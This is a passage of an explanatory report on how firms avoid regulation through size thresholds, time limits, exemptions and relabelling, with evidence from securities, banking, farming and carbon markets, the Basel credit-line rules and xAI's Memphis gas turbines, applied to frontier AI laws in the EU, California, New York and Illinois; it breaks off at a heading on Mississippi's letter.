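# How temporary, internal or experimental status lets frontier AI activity escape oversight

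## What makes a rule apply, and how activity can fall outside it

Most regulatory duties, such as obtaining a permit, publishing a report or admitting an inspector, apply only when a certain fact about an activity is true. A firm that can change that fact can sometimes continue the activity and escape the duty. For example, the AI company xAI has used gas turbines on trailers in Southaven, Mississippi, to power its data centres just across the state line in Memphis. News From The States reported that there were 69 turbines. According to Our Tupelo's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that it needed no air permit because the turbines were "mobile" and would run for less than 12 months, which made them "temporary".

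The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models. A company's obligations under these laws depend on some mix of how much computation went into a model, how much revenue the company has, and whether outsiders can use the model. Companies have at least some control over all of these factors.

### Triggers, thresholds and exemptions

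A legal duty's *trigger* is the fact that makes it apply, which can be a sale, a date or a quantity. A *threshold* is a number above which a duty begins. An *exemption* is a category of activity that legislators deliberately left out of a law that would otherwise cover it.

An activity can fall outside a law because it never meets the law's trigger or because the law exempts it. A start-up that trains a small model in New York never meets the trigger of the state's frontier AI law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. A New York university that trained a very large model would meet it, but the act exempts accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research. Firms therefore have a reason to adjust the amount that a threshold measures, or to adjust how they describe their work so that it fits an exemption.

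Legislators have decent reasons for writing these limits, such as sparing small firms. In the opening findings of *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, the legislature said it aimed to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It left those companies out knowingly, and perhaps only temporarily, since it also conceded that their models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need more legislation.

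Another reason is to protect research, as New York's university exemption does. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, has a broader exemption. *Recital 97* (an explanatory paragraph at the front of the law, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu) excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market. Concern for research also influenced the rough test for whether a model is general-purpose, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set at 10^23 arithmetic operations. The Commission had proposed a different figure in its consultation, but changed it after deciding that its examples below 10^23, which came from academic groups and research non-profits, did not represent the models the Act should cover.

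To make rules practical to enforce, officials also look for conditions that a company can check by itself, because no regulator can study every model in detail. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology recommends updates to the law's definitions each year, and it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The drawback is that a company that can tell in advance what a rule covers can also plan around it.

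### Avoidance and evasion

*Avoidance* means lawfully arranging an activity so that a duty does not apply, as when a developer stops training just short of a compute threshold. *Evasion* means breaking a duty that does apply, or concealing the breach. A developer that passes the EU's threshold and does not notify the Commission has broken the law, and the Commission can then classify the model on its own initiative and fine the company.

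People disagree about whether an arrangement avoids a rule or violates it, and the answer can depend on how an exemption is read. Mississippi's regulator treated xAI's trailers as exempt, while the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued the company over the missing permits, as Canary Media reported in *Elon Musk's xAI adds more unpermitted gas generators for data centers*.

### Four ways to stay outside

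Firms that want to stay outside a rule have four main methods.

- Shrink: a café owner keeps 49 seats because a stricter fire rule begins at 50.
- Split: an office manager who needs approval for any purchase over $1,000 places two orders of $600.
- Retime: a shopkeeper who pays tax on the stock in the shop on 31 December holds a clearance sale that week.
- Relabel: a landlord calls a long-term tenant a "guest" to escape tenancy law.

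Shrinking is the only one of the four that necessarily reduces the activity, so it may give the public some of what the rule was meant to provide. Splitting leaves the total unchanged, and retiming often does too. Relabelling changes only the paperwork, though the new label sometimes requires a small physical change, such as adding wheels.

Moving elsewhere is a fifth possibility, but it offers little help to a company that wants customers in these places. The EU's rules apply to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. In *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the law firm Crowell & Moring interprets the three state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states.

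### Training compute, external deployment and internal use

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Engineers count these in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A model consists largely of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts gradually as the model works through examples. The total compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, as the European Commission explains, so doubling both quadruples the compute.

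The thresholds in AI law are powers of ten, which makes them look closer together than they are. The Commission associates 10^23 FLOP with a model of about one billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. The EU's main threshold, 10^25, is a hundred times higher, and the American states' threshold, 10^26, is ten times higher again. A computer performing a billion billion operations per second would need about four months to reach 10^25 and just over three years to reach 10^26.

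Regulators like to use compute as a measure because developers have to budget for it. The Commission expects companies to estimate the total before a large training run starts, and the duty to notify can arise before the run ends. But the Commission also calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The risk comes from what a model can do, which the amount of compute used to train it indicates only roughly.

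Whether a rule applies can also depend on who uses the model once it works. *External deployment* means making a model available to people outside the company that built it, through a chat website, a downloadable file, or an interface that lets other companies' software call on it. *Internal use* means running the model for real work inside the company without offering it to outsiders. For example, engineers might have it write software or run experiments on its successor.

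Outside testers often get a model before customers do, which complicates this. Under all three state laws, a developer "deploys" a frontier model when it lets an outside party use, modify or copy the model, or combine it with other software. All three exclude access given mainly so that someone can help develop or evaluate the model, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also excludes access for research.

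### What starts the duties in four enacted laws

The table gives the main triggers in each law as it stood in early December 2026. The EU entries follow the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, in which *Article 51* sets the compute threshold and *Article 52* sets the notification deadline. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

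| Law | Compute line | Company-size line | Event that starts the duty | Internal use mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model chapter | Over 10^25 FLOP: presumption of "systemic risk", which brings the stricter duties | None | Placing the model on the EU market; for notification, passing the compute line or learning that the model will pass it (two weeks) | Yes, in Recital 97, which leaves out some purely internal use |
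| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million in group revenue in the previous calendar year, for the fuller duties | Being a large frontier developer (safety framework); deploying a new model (transparency report); discovering a critical safety incident (report within 15 days) | Yes: the framework must cover it, and the state receives regular summaries of risk assessments |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Same as California | Same as California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; also developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state (disclosure statement) | Yes, as in California |
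| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | As in New York, with the disclosure statement due from 2027 and the framework and yearly outside audits from 2028 | Yes, as in California |

The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* observes that the three state laws share their scope, definitions and core duties. Long passages match word for word, but there are small differences. California and New York cover a developer that has started training and "intends to use" more than 10^26 operations. The Illinois definition doesn't mention intention, so it is less clear whether it covers a company halfway through a training run.

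Any developer above the compute threshold must report critical safety incidents and publish a basic transparency report with each new model, whatever its revenue. Developers that are also above the revenue threshold must publish a safety framework (a document on how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk), summarise their risk assessments and report on internal use. New York first defined large developers by compute. The legislature then switched to revenue, which narrowed the group, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Some developers may have left the category as a result, without changing anything they did.

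The states and the EU set different compute thresholds and give them different legal effects. The states make the threshold part of the definition, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is. Writing about the Illinois law in 2026, Crowell & Moring counted only a handful of models above the threshold and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. In the EU, exceeding 10^25 operations creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. The developer can argue that it does not, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Keeping a training run below the threshold is therefore a much more reliable way to avoid the state rules than the EU ones.

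Legislators clearly anticipated that developers might split companies or training runs to stay below a threshold. The state laws add a company's revenue to that of its affiliates, and they add later fine-tuning to the original training run. The EU counts cumulative compute. These *aggregation rules* combine related parts before comparing the total with the threshold. Legislators have paid less attention to timing. Because the revenue test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, a developer that first passes $500 million in 2027 does not become a large frontier developer until 2028.

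Relabelling depends mostly on the fourth column, where the EU entry is the least clear. Under Recital 97 of the Act, the duties for general-purpose models apply once the models are placed on the market, but models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties. Article 55, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The Commission's guidelines go further and treat internal use as placing on the market when the model is used in processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, still finds it uncertain how the Act treats general-purpose models that stay inside the company.

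### Gap, motive and evidence

A sound accusation that companies are using a gap in the law must show that the gap exists, that someone has a motive to use it, and that there is evidence someone did. Finding an opening in a table like this addresses only the first point.

A developer can train a strong model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fall outside the state laws. The text of the statutes is enough to establish this.

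Motive is harder to establish, because it depends on whether the duty is more burdensome than the workaround. The duties may be fairly light. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington think tank, found that the strictest state bills failed and that measures close to existing industry practice became law. California's legislature noted that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. Such a company saves little by staying under a rule's threshold, and may give up performance to do so. The penalties are also modest. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold. However, a published framework binds a large developer to its own promises, and some companies may want to avoid that commitment or keep their plans private. The motive is probably weak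 for most of the largest developers and stronger for a company that has not yet built a safety framework.

Evidence of use is the hardest to get, because there is nearly always an innocent explanation. The developer may have stopped at 9 × 10^25 because it ran short of chips, or because better algorithms made a larger run unnecessary. (The EU's legislators expected algorithms to reduce the compute needed, and Article 51 directs the Commission to adjust the thresholds as algorithms improve.) A single model below the line is therefore weak evidence. An internal message that tied the size of the run to the legal line would be strong evidence, and so would a pattern across the industry, with many models just under 10^26 and hardly any just above it.

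## Staying just below a size threshold

Pollution and financial regulators have used size thresholds for decades, so researchers can check their records for firms clustering just below a threshold. Economists call this *bunching*, which means that there are more firms just under the threshold than there would be if sizes were distributed smoothly. *Size-Based Environmental Regulation* (Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker, 2025) lists thresholds from Canada, China, the EU, South Africa and the United States, based on measures such as tons of emissions, the number of animals on a farm or the number of customers a water company serves.

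### When shrinking pays

Suppose a rule applies to every firm larger than some size T, and complying costs a fixed amount F each year. Total cost then jumps by F at T, so a firm just above T is worse off than one just below it. Economists call such a threshold a *notch*. Income tax brackets usually work differently, because the higher rate applies only to income above the threshold, so earning one more dollar doesn't reduce a person's after-tax income.

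Let z be the size the firm would choose if there were no rule. If z is below the threshold T, the rule changes nothing. If z is above T, the firm's best choice is either to stay at z and pay F or to shrink to T and pay nothing. Shrinking below T would lose more profit without saving anything.

The profit lost by shrinking depends on how far the firm has to go. At its best size a firm is at the top of its profit curve, where the curve is flat, so the first unit it gives up costs almost nothing. Each further unit costs more than the one before. Close to its peak, a smooth curve looks like a parabola, so the loss from moving from z down to T is about k(z − T)^2 / 2, where k measures how sharply the curve bends. The firm shrinks when this loss is less than the cost of obeying the rule:

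k(z − T)^2 / 2 < F, or equivalently z < T + √(2F/k).

Suppose a rule applies to factories above a threshold of 100 tons of pollution a year, complying costs $50,000 a year, and k is 250. Then √(2 × 50,000 / 250) = √400 = 20, so every factory whose best size is between 100 and 120 tons will shrink to avoid crossing the threshold.

| Best size without the rule | Profit lost by shrinking to 100 tons | Cost of obeying the rule | Cheaper choice |
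|---|---|---|---|
| 105 tons | $3,125 | $50,000 | Shrink |
| 110 tons | $12,500 | $50,000 | Shrink |
| 119 tons | $45,125 | $50,000 | Shrink |
| 130 tons | $112,500 | $50,000 | Stay and obey |

The factory whose best size is 119 tons gives up over $45,000 of profit to avoid a $50,000 bill, so it ends up less than $5,000 better off than if it had stayed at that size and paid. If best sizes are spread evenly between 100 and 120 tons, the factories that shrink lose about a third of the $50,000 on average.

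Because of the square root, the range grows more slowly than the cost of the rule. If F rises fourfold, to $200,000, the range only doubles, to 40 tons. Because the range depends on both F and k, an expensive rule can produce the same bunching as a cheap one if the firms it covers find it harder to shrink. This makes it hard to judge how burdensome a rule is by counting the firms below its threshold.

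Many real rules also raise the cost of each unit above the threshold, for example by making a firm buy a permit for every ton it emits. More firms then have a reason to come down to the threshold, and those that stay above it have a reason to cut back a little.

### Measuring bunching at the $75 million line

Researchers cannot observe the size a firm would have chosen without the rule, so they estimate how many firms would have been near the threshold without it and compare that with the actual number.

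The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after a run of accounting scandals, is a good example. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to vouch for a company's internal controls over its accounts, which small companies found expensive. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, delayed the requirement for companies with a *public float* (the market value of the shares that outsiders hold) below $75 million. The SEC extended the delay several times, and Congress made the exemption permanent in 2010.

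Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, collected public float figures from companies' annual reports for 1993 to 2015. The procedure had four steps:

1. Sort the observations between $50 million and $150 million into bins $1 million wide. Each observation is one company in one year.
2. Set aside the bins from $66 million to $83 million, where the threshold may have changed companies' behaviour.
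3. Fit a smooth curve to the other bins and extend it across the gap.
4. Subtract the number of companies on the curve from the number actually there, just below the line.

For 2003 to 2015, the curve put 1,121 observations between $66 million and $75 million. The actual number was 1,272, an excess of 151, or about 12% of the observations in that range. Dharmapala found no excess for the years before the threshold existed.

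The excess also gives a rough estimate of how far companies came down to get below the line. The curve had about 125 observations per bin, and 151 divided by 125 is about 1.2. If every company was able to respond, those that would otherwise have been up to about $1.2 million over the line came down below it. In the notation of the factory example, √(2F/k) was about $1.2 million.

This method assumes that the distribution would be smooth without the rule and that companies far from the threshold ignore it. The absence of bunching before 2003 supports the first assumption. Companies also cannot fully control their public float, because it moves with the share price. In an earlier version of the work, *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Securities Regulation*, Dharmapala (2016) found a cluster between $69 million and $71 million as well as one right below $75 million. Some companies had probably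 left themselves a margin in case their shares rose before the day their float was measured.

### A modest effect that faded

An excess of 151 companies over thirteen years is only about 12 a year. Nearly all of it came between 2003 and 2009, when it averaged about 20 a year. Dharmapala found almost no bunching from 2010 to 2015.

The estimate has also fallen as the method has changed. The 2016 version found 257 more observations than the 1,334 expected, and used them to estimate a compliance cost of $4 million to $6 million per company. The later version excludes companies that had already crossed the $75 million threshold. Such a company usually stays subject to the rule until its float drops below $50 million, so it gains nothing by staying at $74 million. Excluding these companies probably explains part of the drop in the estimate.

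The timing of the fade is odd, because staying below the line should have become more valuable once Congress made the exemption permanent. Two other changes may help explain it. In 2007 the body that oversees auditors introduced a new standard, apparently meant to make the audits cheaper. And from 2012 the JOBS Act gave many newly listed companies five years' relief from Section 404(b) based on their revenue, so they no longer had to watch their float.

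Dharmapala concludes that the results cast doubt on claims that the rules are a heavy burden (a large F in the model), but concedes that low bunching could also mean that public float is expensive to manage (a large k).

Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2021), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, tried to separate the two. They studied three public float thresholds: $25 million (introduced in 1992), $75 million (2002) and $700 million (2012). They found bunching just below each threshold while it was in force, but not before or after. Companies near a threshold mostly replaced shares with debt, so Ewens and colleagues used an existing estimate of what it costs a company to carry too much debt to set k, then solved for F. They calculated that disclosure and governance rules together cost the median listed company 4.1% of its market value.

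That number is much less reassuring than Dharmapala's conclusion suggests, and the difference depends largely on k. Dharmapala objects that the calculation assumes companies manage their float entirely by borrowing, and that it uses a particular formula for the cost of borrowing. Earlier accounting research, as Dharmapala reviews it, gives this objection some support, because it found that companies trying to stay under $75 million also cut investment, paid out more cash to shareholders and released bad news in the quarter when their float was measured.

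The two studies do agree that companies avoided the threshold, and they broadly agree on how regulatory costs changed over time. Ewens and colleagues estimate that total regulatory costs rose in the first few years after Sarbanes-Oxley and have fallen since. They also estimate that all the regulatory costs they measured explain only 7.4% of the fall in the likelihood that a private company goes public, so they doubt the popular claim that regulation caused the large drop in the number of public companies.

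### Banks just under $10 billion

The evidence from banks is cleaner. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required banks with more than $10 billion in assets to run yearly stress tests, accept a cap on the debit card fees they charged shops, and report to a new consumer regulator. Banks with more than $50 billion also faced stricter capital and liquidity requirements and had to plan how they would be wound down in an orderly way if they failed.

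Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2023), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, used the distortion in bank sizes around these thresholds to estimate what the rules cost. A fuller account, in a chapter of Alvero's doctoral thesis, *Three Essays in Financial Economics* (2022), shows that banks crowded below both thresholds after 2010 but not before. To test whether managers simply like round numbers, the study also checked $20 billion and $40 billion, which carry no legal consequences, and found nothing unusual. After Congress relaxed many of the rules in 2018, the crowding shrank considerably. It is hard to think of an explanation other than the rules that fits all these findings.

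According to these estimates, the $10 billion rules cost a bank about 0.41% of its annual profit, and the $50 billion rules cost another 0.11%. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, the total is about $4.2 million a year, enough to pay 52 compliance officers. Banks' own survey answers imply much larger costs, but Alvero and colleagues suspect that banks inflate these answers to win lighter regulation.

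The calculation behind the figures closely resembles the factory example. For a bank that finds shrinking and obeying equally attractive, the cost of the rule as a share of profit is about 1 − (1 + x)e^(−x), where x is the logarithm of the bank's best size minus the logarithm of the threshold. For small x this is close to x^2 / 2, the earlier loss formula with k equal to 1. A cost of 0.41% gives an x of about 0.09, so banks with a best size of up to roughly $11 billion shrink to $10 billion. At the $50 billion line, banks with a best size of up to about $52 billion shrink.

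A rule that took less than half a percent of profit led some banks to give up almost a tenth of their assets. Shrinking lowered their profit very little because profit changes slowly with size near its maximum. When avoiding a rule costs a firm so little, even a small saving can be enough reason to do it.

Alvero cites earlier research which found that banks near the thresholds reduced their lending. In Alvero's simulations, this reduces the output of firms that depend on bank loans by about 0.02%. The largest banks gain market share, partly because medium-sized banks limit their own growth.

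### Factories, hog farms and carbon permits

Under the US Clean Air Act, a plant becomes a "major source" when its *potential to emit* a pollutant reaches a threshold, usually 100 tons a year. The threshold is 25 tons in the areas with the worst air and 10 tons in the air quality district around Los Angeles. Major sources face tighter standards and more frequent permit renewals, and in areas with poor air they must pay for emission cuts elsewhere. Regulators also watch them more closely. Ozaltun and colleagues combined eight kinds of inspection, certification and penalty into one index and found that it was half a standard deviation higher for major sources.

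Ozaltun and colleagues used data from the permits of 46,348 facilities in nine states, with about half of the records from Illinois. They found substantial bunching. According to their model, the smallest plant that accepts major-source status has potential emissions of about 124 tons a year. If all plants behaved exactly as the model predicts, none would fall between 100 and 124 tons. Real permits don't fit that pattern exactly, so the model allows for random variation of around 8% in each plant's figure. As of September 2025, they had not published results on whether society would be better off with a different threshold or none.

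Hogs are easier to count than potential emissions. In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tightened its manure rules for farms with more than a certain number of animals (2,500 for hogs). Sneeringer and Key (2011), in *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations*, found that farms avoided these rules, mainly by starting out just below the threshold.

*Stricter Rules Prompt Livestock Producers To Choose Farm Size Just Below Regulatory Cutoff* (Sneeringer and Key, 2012), their later summary for the US Department of Agriculture, reports that in 2002 the sizes of farms that fatten hogs for market varied smoothly across the 2,500-hog threshold. By 2007 there was a sharp break there. Sneeringer and Key estimate that 8% of the farms near the threshold that could have faced the rules avoided them by staying under it, and up to 23% in some states. The industry as a whole was moving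 towards larger farms, which can raise each hog more cheaply, so the farms that stayed small gave up some of that saving.

California's carbon market shows a similar pattern among newcomers. Firms in the scheme need permits for their greenhouse gas emissions unless they emit less than 25,000 tons a year. *Size-Dependent Exemptions in Cap-and-Trade and Aggregate Productivity* (Oumarou, 2024) covers a period in which the average permit price rose from $10 to $22 a ton. At $22, a firm that crossed the threshold and had to pay for all its emissions would owe about $550,000 a year, before counting any free permits.

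Oumarou compared emissions in 2011, before the scheme began, with emissions in 2013. In 2013, firms clustered just below 25,000 tons, and the number of firms dropped at that threshold. When Oumarou kept only the firms that were also in the 2011 data, the cluster disappeared. Formal tests find a significant break at the threshold in only some years after the scheme began (2015, 2017, 2020 and 2021). The firms that were not in the 2011 data could include older plants that had not reported before, so some of them may not have chosen their size with the rule in mind.

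Still, it makes sense for new firms to respond more. An existing farm that cut its herd would have half-empty barns, and an existing factory would have to replace machinery, but a farmer who has yet to build can order a slightly smaller barn. In the model, the newcomer has a lower k, so the same rule affects it over a wider range of sizes. (A developer that decides the size of each training run afresh may be closer to the newcomer than to the established factory.) A study that tracks only existing firms, or only the first year or two after a rule begins, can therefore miss most of the avoidance.

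### Does shrinking do harm?

Bunching just below a threshold shows that firms responded to the rule. Whether the public lost anything depends partly on what the firms changed, which is often unclear from the size data.

Potential to emit, for example, is an engineering estimate of the pollution a permit allows, based on the plant's design, its pollution controls and any limits on its operating hours. In the data of Ozaltun and colleagues, plants near the threshold emit only about a fifth of their potential. One plant might get below the threshold by installing a filter that reduces its pollution. Another might accept a limit on night shifts it never intended to run, which would leave its emissions unchanged. The permit records would list both plants at 99 tons. Ozaltun and colleagues describe the estimates as hard but not impossible to manipulate.

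Even when a firm really does shrink, the effect is mixed, because the smaller firm escapes the rule. For example, a farm might ideally keep 2,700 hogs, and a manure rule might cut the runoff from each hog by 20%.

- With no rule, the river gets the runoff of 2,700 hogs.
- If the farm obeys the rule, the river gets the equivalent of 2,160.
- If the farm shrinks to 2,500 to avoid the rule, the river gets the runoff of 2,500.

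Shrinking is better for the river than having no rule, but worse than compliance unless the rule cuts runoff per hog by less than about 7%. Few regulators would adopt a rule that weak, so when firms avoid a useful rule by shrinking slightly, the public usually gets only a small part of the intended benefit. It gets even less if other exempt farms raise the hogs the farmer gave up, or if the farmer divides a large herd between two nominally separate farms.

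In *Size-based regulation and water quality*, Chen, Lade and colleagues (2025) matched records of Iowa hog farms with readings from downstream pollution monitors to test the effects of the 2003 manure rules. Ammonia levels fell by 6 to 8 percentage points downstream of the large farms that had to follow the new rules, and fell most in months of heavy rain. Pollution rose downstream of mid-sized farms, which were exempt. Mid-sized farms had also become more common relative to large ones, and the researchers estimate that the regulation did little for water quality overall.

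The Iowa results are the most direct evidence of harm among these studies, but avoidance may not explain all of the harm. Some mid-sized farms would have opened anyway, and the rules might have achieved little even if no farm had chosen its size to avoid them. The results do show that a rule can work on the firms it covers and still fail to improve the overall outcome if enough activity takes place below the threshold.

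Staying just below a size threshold may have undermined a water rule in Iowa, but the same behaviour looks close to harmless in California's carbon market. Oumarou found that exempt firms there were on average about 40% of all firms but produced only 1.12% of emissions. By 2020 they were half of the firms and still produced only 1.5%, so clustering just below the 25,000-ton threshold can't do much damage to the climate. Oumarou emphasises the economic cost. The exemption keeps resources in less productive firms, and removing it would raise productivity by about 0.2%.

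A company that lowers its public float by replacing shares with debt runs the same business as before. Ewens and colleagues found no change in operations among companies near the thresholds. Investors lose an outside check on the company's accounts and gain at most a share of the money saved.

### When only the measurement improves

European car makers went much further. The rule they face limits the average carbon emissions of the cars each company sells, so it isn't a size threshold, but their case allows a comparison between the emissions figure regulators used and the cars' actual emissions.

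The EU announced the limits in 2007 and began enforcing them in 2012, based on fuel consumption in a laboratory test. The test allowed car makers to tape over the seams in the bodywork, remove the side mirrors and over-inflate the tyres. Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared the test results with the fuel that more than 250,000 Dutch drivers bought over twelve years. The gap between test and road was small and fairly stable for cars built before 2007, but averaged more than 50% for 2014 models. They estimate that about 65% of the improvement in fuel economy since the policy began was false. Valuing carbon at $40 a ton, they put the value of the missing reductions across Europe at $1.2 billion a year between 2010 and 2014.

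Reynaert and Sallee argue that buyers may have been better off, even though they paid for fuel savings they never got. Their reasoning starts with a market that has no emissions rule, where a misleading rating hurts buyers in two ways. They choose the wrong car, and they pay more for it because it seems better than it is.

Gaming an emissions test affects prices differently when the rule is strict. Car makers that comply honestly have to sell more of their efficient models, and buyers end up with cars they like less. Gaming the test lets companies meet the limit without this change, which lowers their costs, and competition passes some of the savings on to customers through lower prices. False ratings still lead buyers to make mistakes, but in Reynaert and Sallee's simulations of the European car market, the benefit from prices was about ten times as large as the harm from those mistakes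 over a wide range of assumptions. Buyers gained overall even when the ratings completely fooled them.

The argument is sound, but it covers only car buyers. Reynaert and Sallee deliberately leave out the damage from the extra carbon, and they say gaming does not help society as a whole unless the rule was too strict to begin with. The emissions limit existed to protect people outside the sale, and buyers gained because the companies avoided the cost of protecting those people.

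## Temporary status: time limits and the power plants behind AI data centres

Some legal duties begin only after an activity has gone on for a set period. These time limits work like size thresholds but are often easier to avoid. A farmer who wants 2,700 hogs but keeps 2,500 to avoid a size threshold gives up 200 hogs, while a firm that wants to operate for three years under a one-year limit may be able to restart the count and give up almost nothing.

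Suppose a town requires a permit for any food van that stays on one spot for more than 28 days, and a van owner wants to trade there for 90. The owner can leave on day 28, or restart the count by driving away for a night or swapping the van for an identical one from the same company. Covering D days under a limit of L days takes ⌈D/L⌉ − 1 restarts, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here 90/28 rounds up to 4, so the owner needs three restarts. At $40 each in fuel and lost sales, they cost $120 in total. Restarting saves the owner money whenever the permit would cost more than that, but the street has a food van on it for 90 days with or without the permit.

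Whether this works depends on how the town drafts the rule. The rule can count days for each van or for each parking spot. It can restart the count after a break of one night, or only after six months. A van that overstays may need a permit for its whole stay, or only for the days after the 28th.

### The 364-day credit line

Bank supervisors created one of the best-known time limits in financial regulation. Banks fund part of their lending with *capital*, shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from the main financial centres, agreed on an international minimum, now called Basel I. Banks had to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk, and loans to ordinary companies counted in full.

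A credit line is a bank's promise to lend up to a certain amount when the customer asks. No loan exists until the customer draws on the line, but the bank still carries a risk, because companies tend to draw on their lines when they are in trouble. Basel I therefore converted each unused line into an equivalent amount of lending. For a line that the bank could not cancel at will, the conversion factor was 50% if the original term was more than a year, and zero if it was a year or less. The capital a bank needed was:

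unused line × conversion factor × risk weight × 8%.

An unused $100 million line to an ordinary company, with a term of more than a year, therefore required $100 million × 50% × 100% × 8%, or $4 million, in capital. A 364-day line required none. If shareholders expect to earn ten percentage points more than the bank pays its other lenders, holding $4 million less capital is worth about $400,000 a year, or 0.4% of the line, which is large compared with an annual fee that is often well under 1%.

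The committee's test used a credit line's original term, so a five-year line in its last year still counted as a long one. But the committee did not rule out renewal, so a bank could sell a 364-day line, review the customer's finances as the year ended, and sell another.

The 364-day line became a standard product. Plosser and Santos, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, looked for the rule's effect on prices in *The Cost of Bank Regulatory Capital* (2018) by comparing lines of up to a year with longer lines, before and after the rules changed. After Basel I, short lines became cheaper relative to long ones, both in the fee on the unused part and in the interest margin on money the customer drew. When Basel II raised the capital requirement for short lines, their relative price rose again. Another trend in the loan market might explain one of these shifts, but other trends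 are unlikely to explain both.

Prices show that the exemption was worth money to banks and that borrowers got some of it. They are weaker evidence of how many borrowers would have taken a longer line without the exemption. Many companies use these lines to back up commercial paper (debt repaid within about nine months) and might have been happy with a one-year line anyway. A short line is also slightly safer for the bank, which can refuse to renew it if the customer's finances get worse. The public therefore got a little added safety in return for the exemption, at least where banks were willing to refuse.

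Before the 2007 financial crisis, large banks set up separate companies, called conduits, that held long-term assets such as mortgage securities and funded them by issuing short-term debt, known as paper. The banks guaranteed this paper, commonly through short-term credit lines, so they had to hold little or no capital against the guarantees. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, in *Securitization without Risk Transfer* (2013), found that when investors stopped buying the paper in 2007, the banks bore most of the losses and outside investors bore few. The banks had carried the long-term risk even where their guarantees were written as short-term commitments.

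The Basel Committee closed the gap in two steps. The table shows the capital a bank needs for the same unused $100 million line under the standard method in each accord.

| Accord | Term of up to one year | Term of more than one year | Saving from a 364-day line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel I (1988) | $0 | $4 million | $4 million |
| Basel II (2004) | $1.6 million | $4 million | $2.4 million |
| Final Basel III standards (2017) | $3.2 million | $3.2 million | None |

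Basel II reduced the reward for keeping a commitment under a year, and the 2017 standards removed it by applying a 40% factor whatever the term. The drawback is that a bank now needs as much capital for a commitment that really does end after six months as for one that lasts five years. But if the bank can cancel the line at any time without notice, the factor is only 10% and the capital falls to $800,000. Presumably some banks that would have shortened the contract now add a right to cancel instead.

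### Turbines in Memphis

xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, built its first large data centre, Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. The local grid could not immediately supply all the electricity it needed, so the company brought in gas turbines. An anonymous wiki that collects papers on the dispute, *Primary documents*, dates the first sightings to June 2024.

The Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, told NPR that year that it regulated gas generators only if they stayed in one place for more than 364 days. On 2 July 2025 it granted a permit to CTC Property, an xAI affiliate. The permit described the turbines as new construction, although any that had arrived in June 2024 had been there for over a year by then. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the NAACP, alleges that xAI ran at least 35 turbines at Colossus without the required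 permits, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026).

Local leaders defended the arrangement with an argument that the NAACP calls the "nonroad engine loophole". The Clean Air Act treats pollution from things that move very differently from pollution from things that stay put. For a bulldozer or a lawnmower, the law mainly regulates the manufacturer, who has to show that the engine is clean enough to sell. For a power plant, it regulates the operator, who may need a permit before building anything. A generator on a trailer could be either, so EPA has a definition that sorts them. In simplified form, it has four parts:

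1. An engine can be a nonroad engine if it is portable. Wheels, skids, carrying handles or a trailer are all signs of this.
2. A portable engine does not qualify if it "remains or will remain" at one location for more than 12 consecutive months.
3. If another engine replaces it at that location to do the same or a similar job, the time of both engines counts towards the 12 months.
4. An engine does not qualify if EPA already regulates it under its performance standards for new stationary sources.

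Most of the food-van owner's tricks would fail under this definition. The third part counts time by location, so swapping one engine for another gains no time. The words "will remain" in the second part make the operator's plans relevant, so an operator who installs a generator intending to keep it for 18 months has a stationary source from the first day and can't claim a year's exemption.

For large turbines, the fourth part matters most. EPA has had performance standards for stationary turbines for decades. According to DeSoto County News, the federal definition covers turbines that are "not self-propelled or intended to be propelled while performing [their] function", including those mounted on a vehicle to make them portable. A turbine on a parked trailer fits this description fairly closely. In January 2026, EPA wrote that it had historically regulated even portable turbines as stationary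 sources, which the NAACP pointed out in a response about the Memphis site.

### Mississippi's letter
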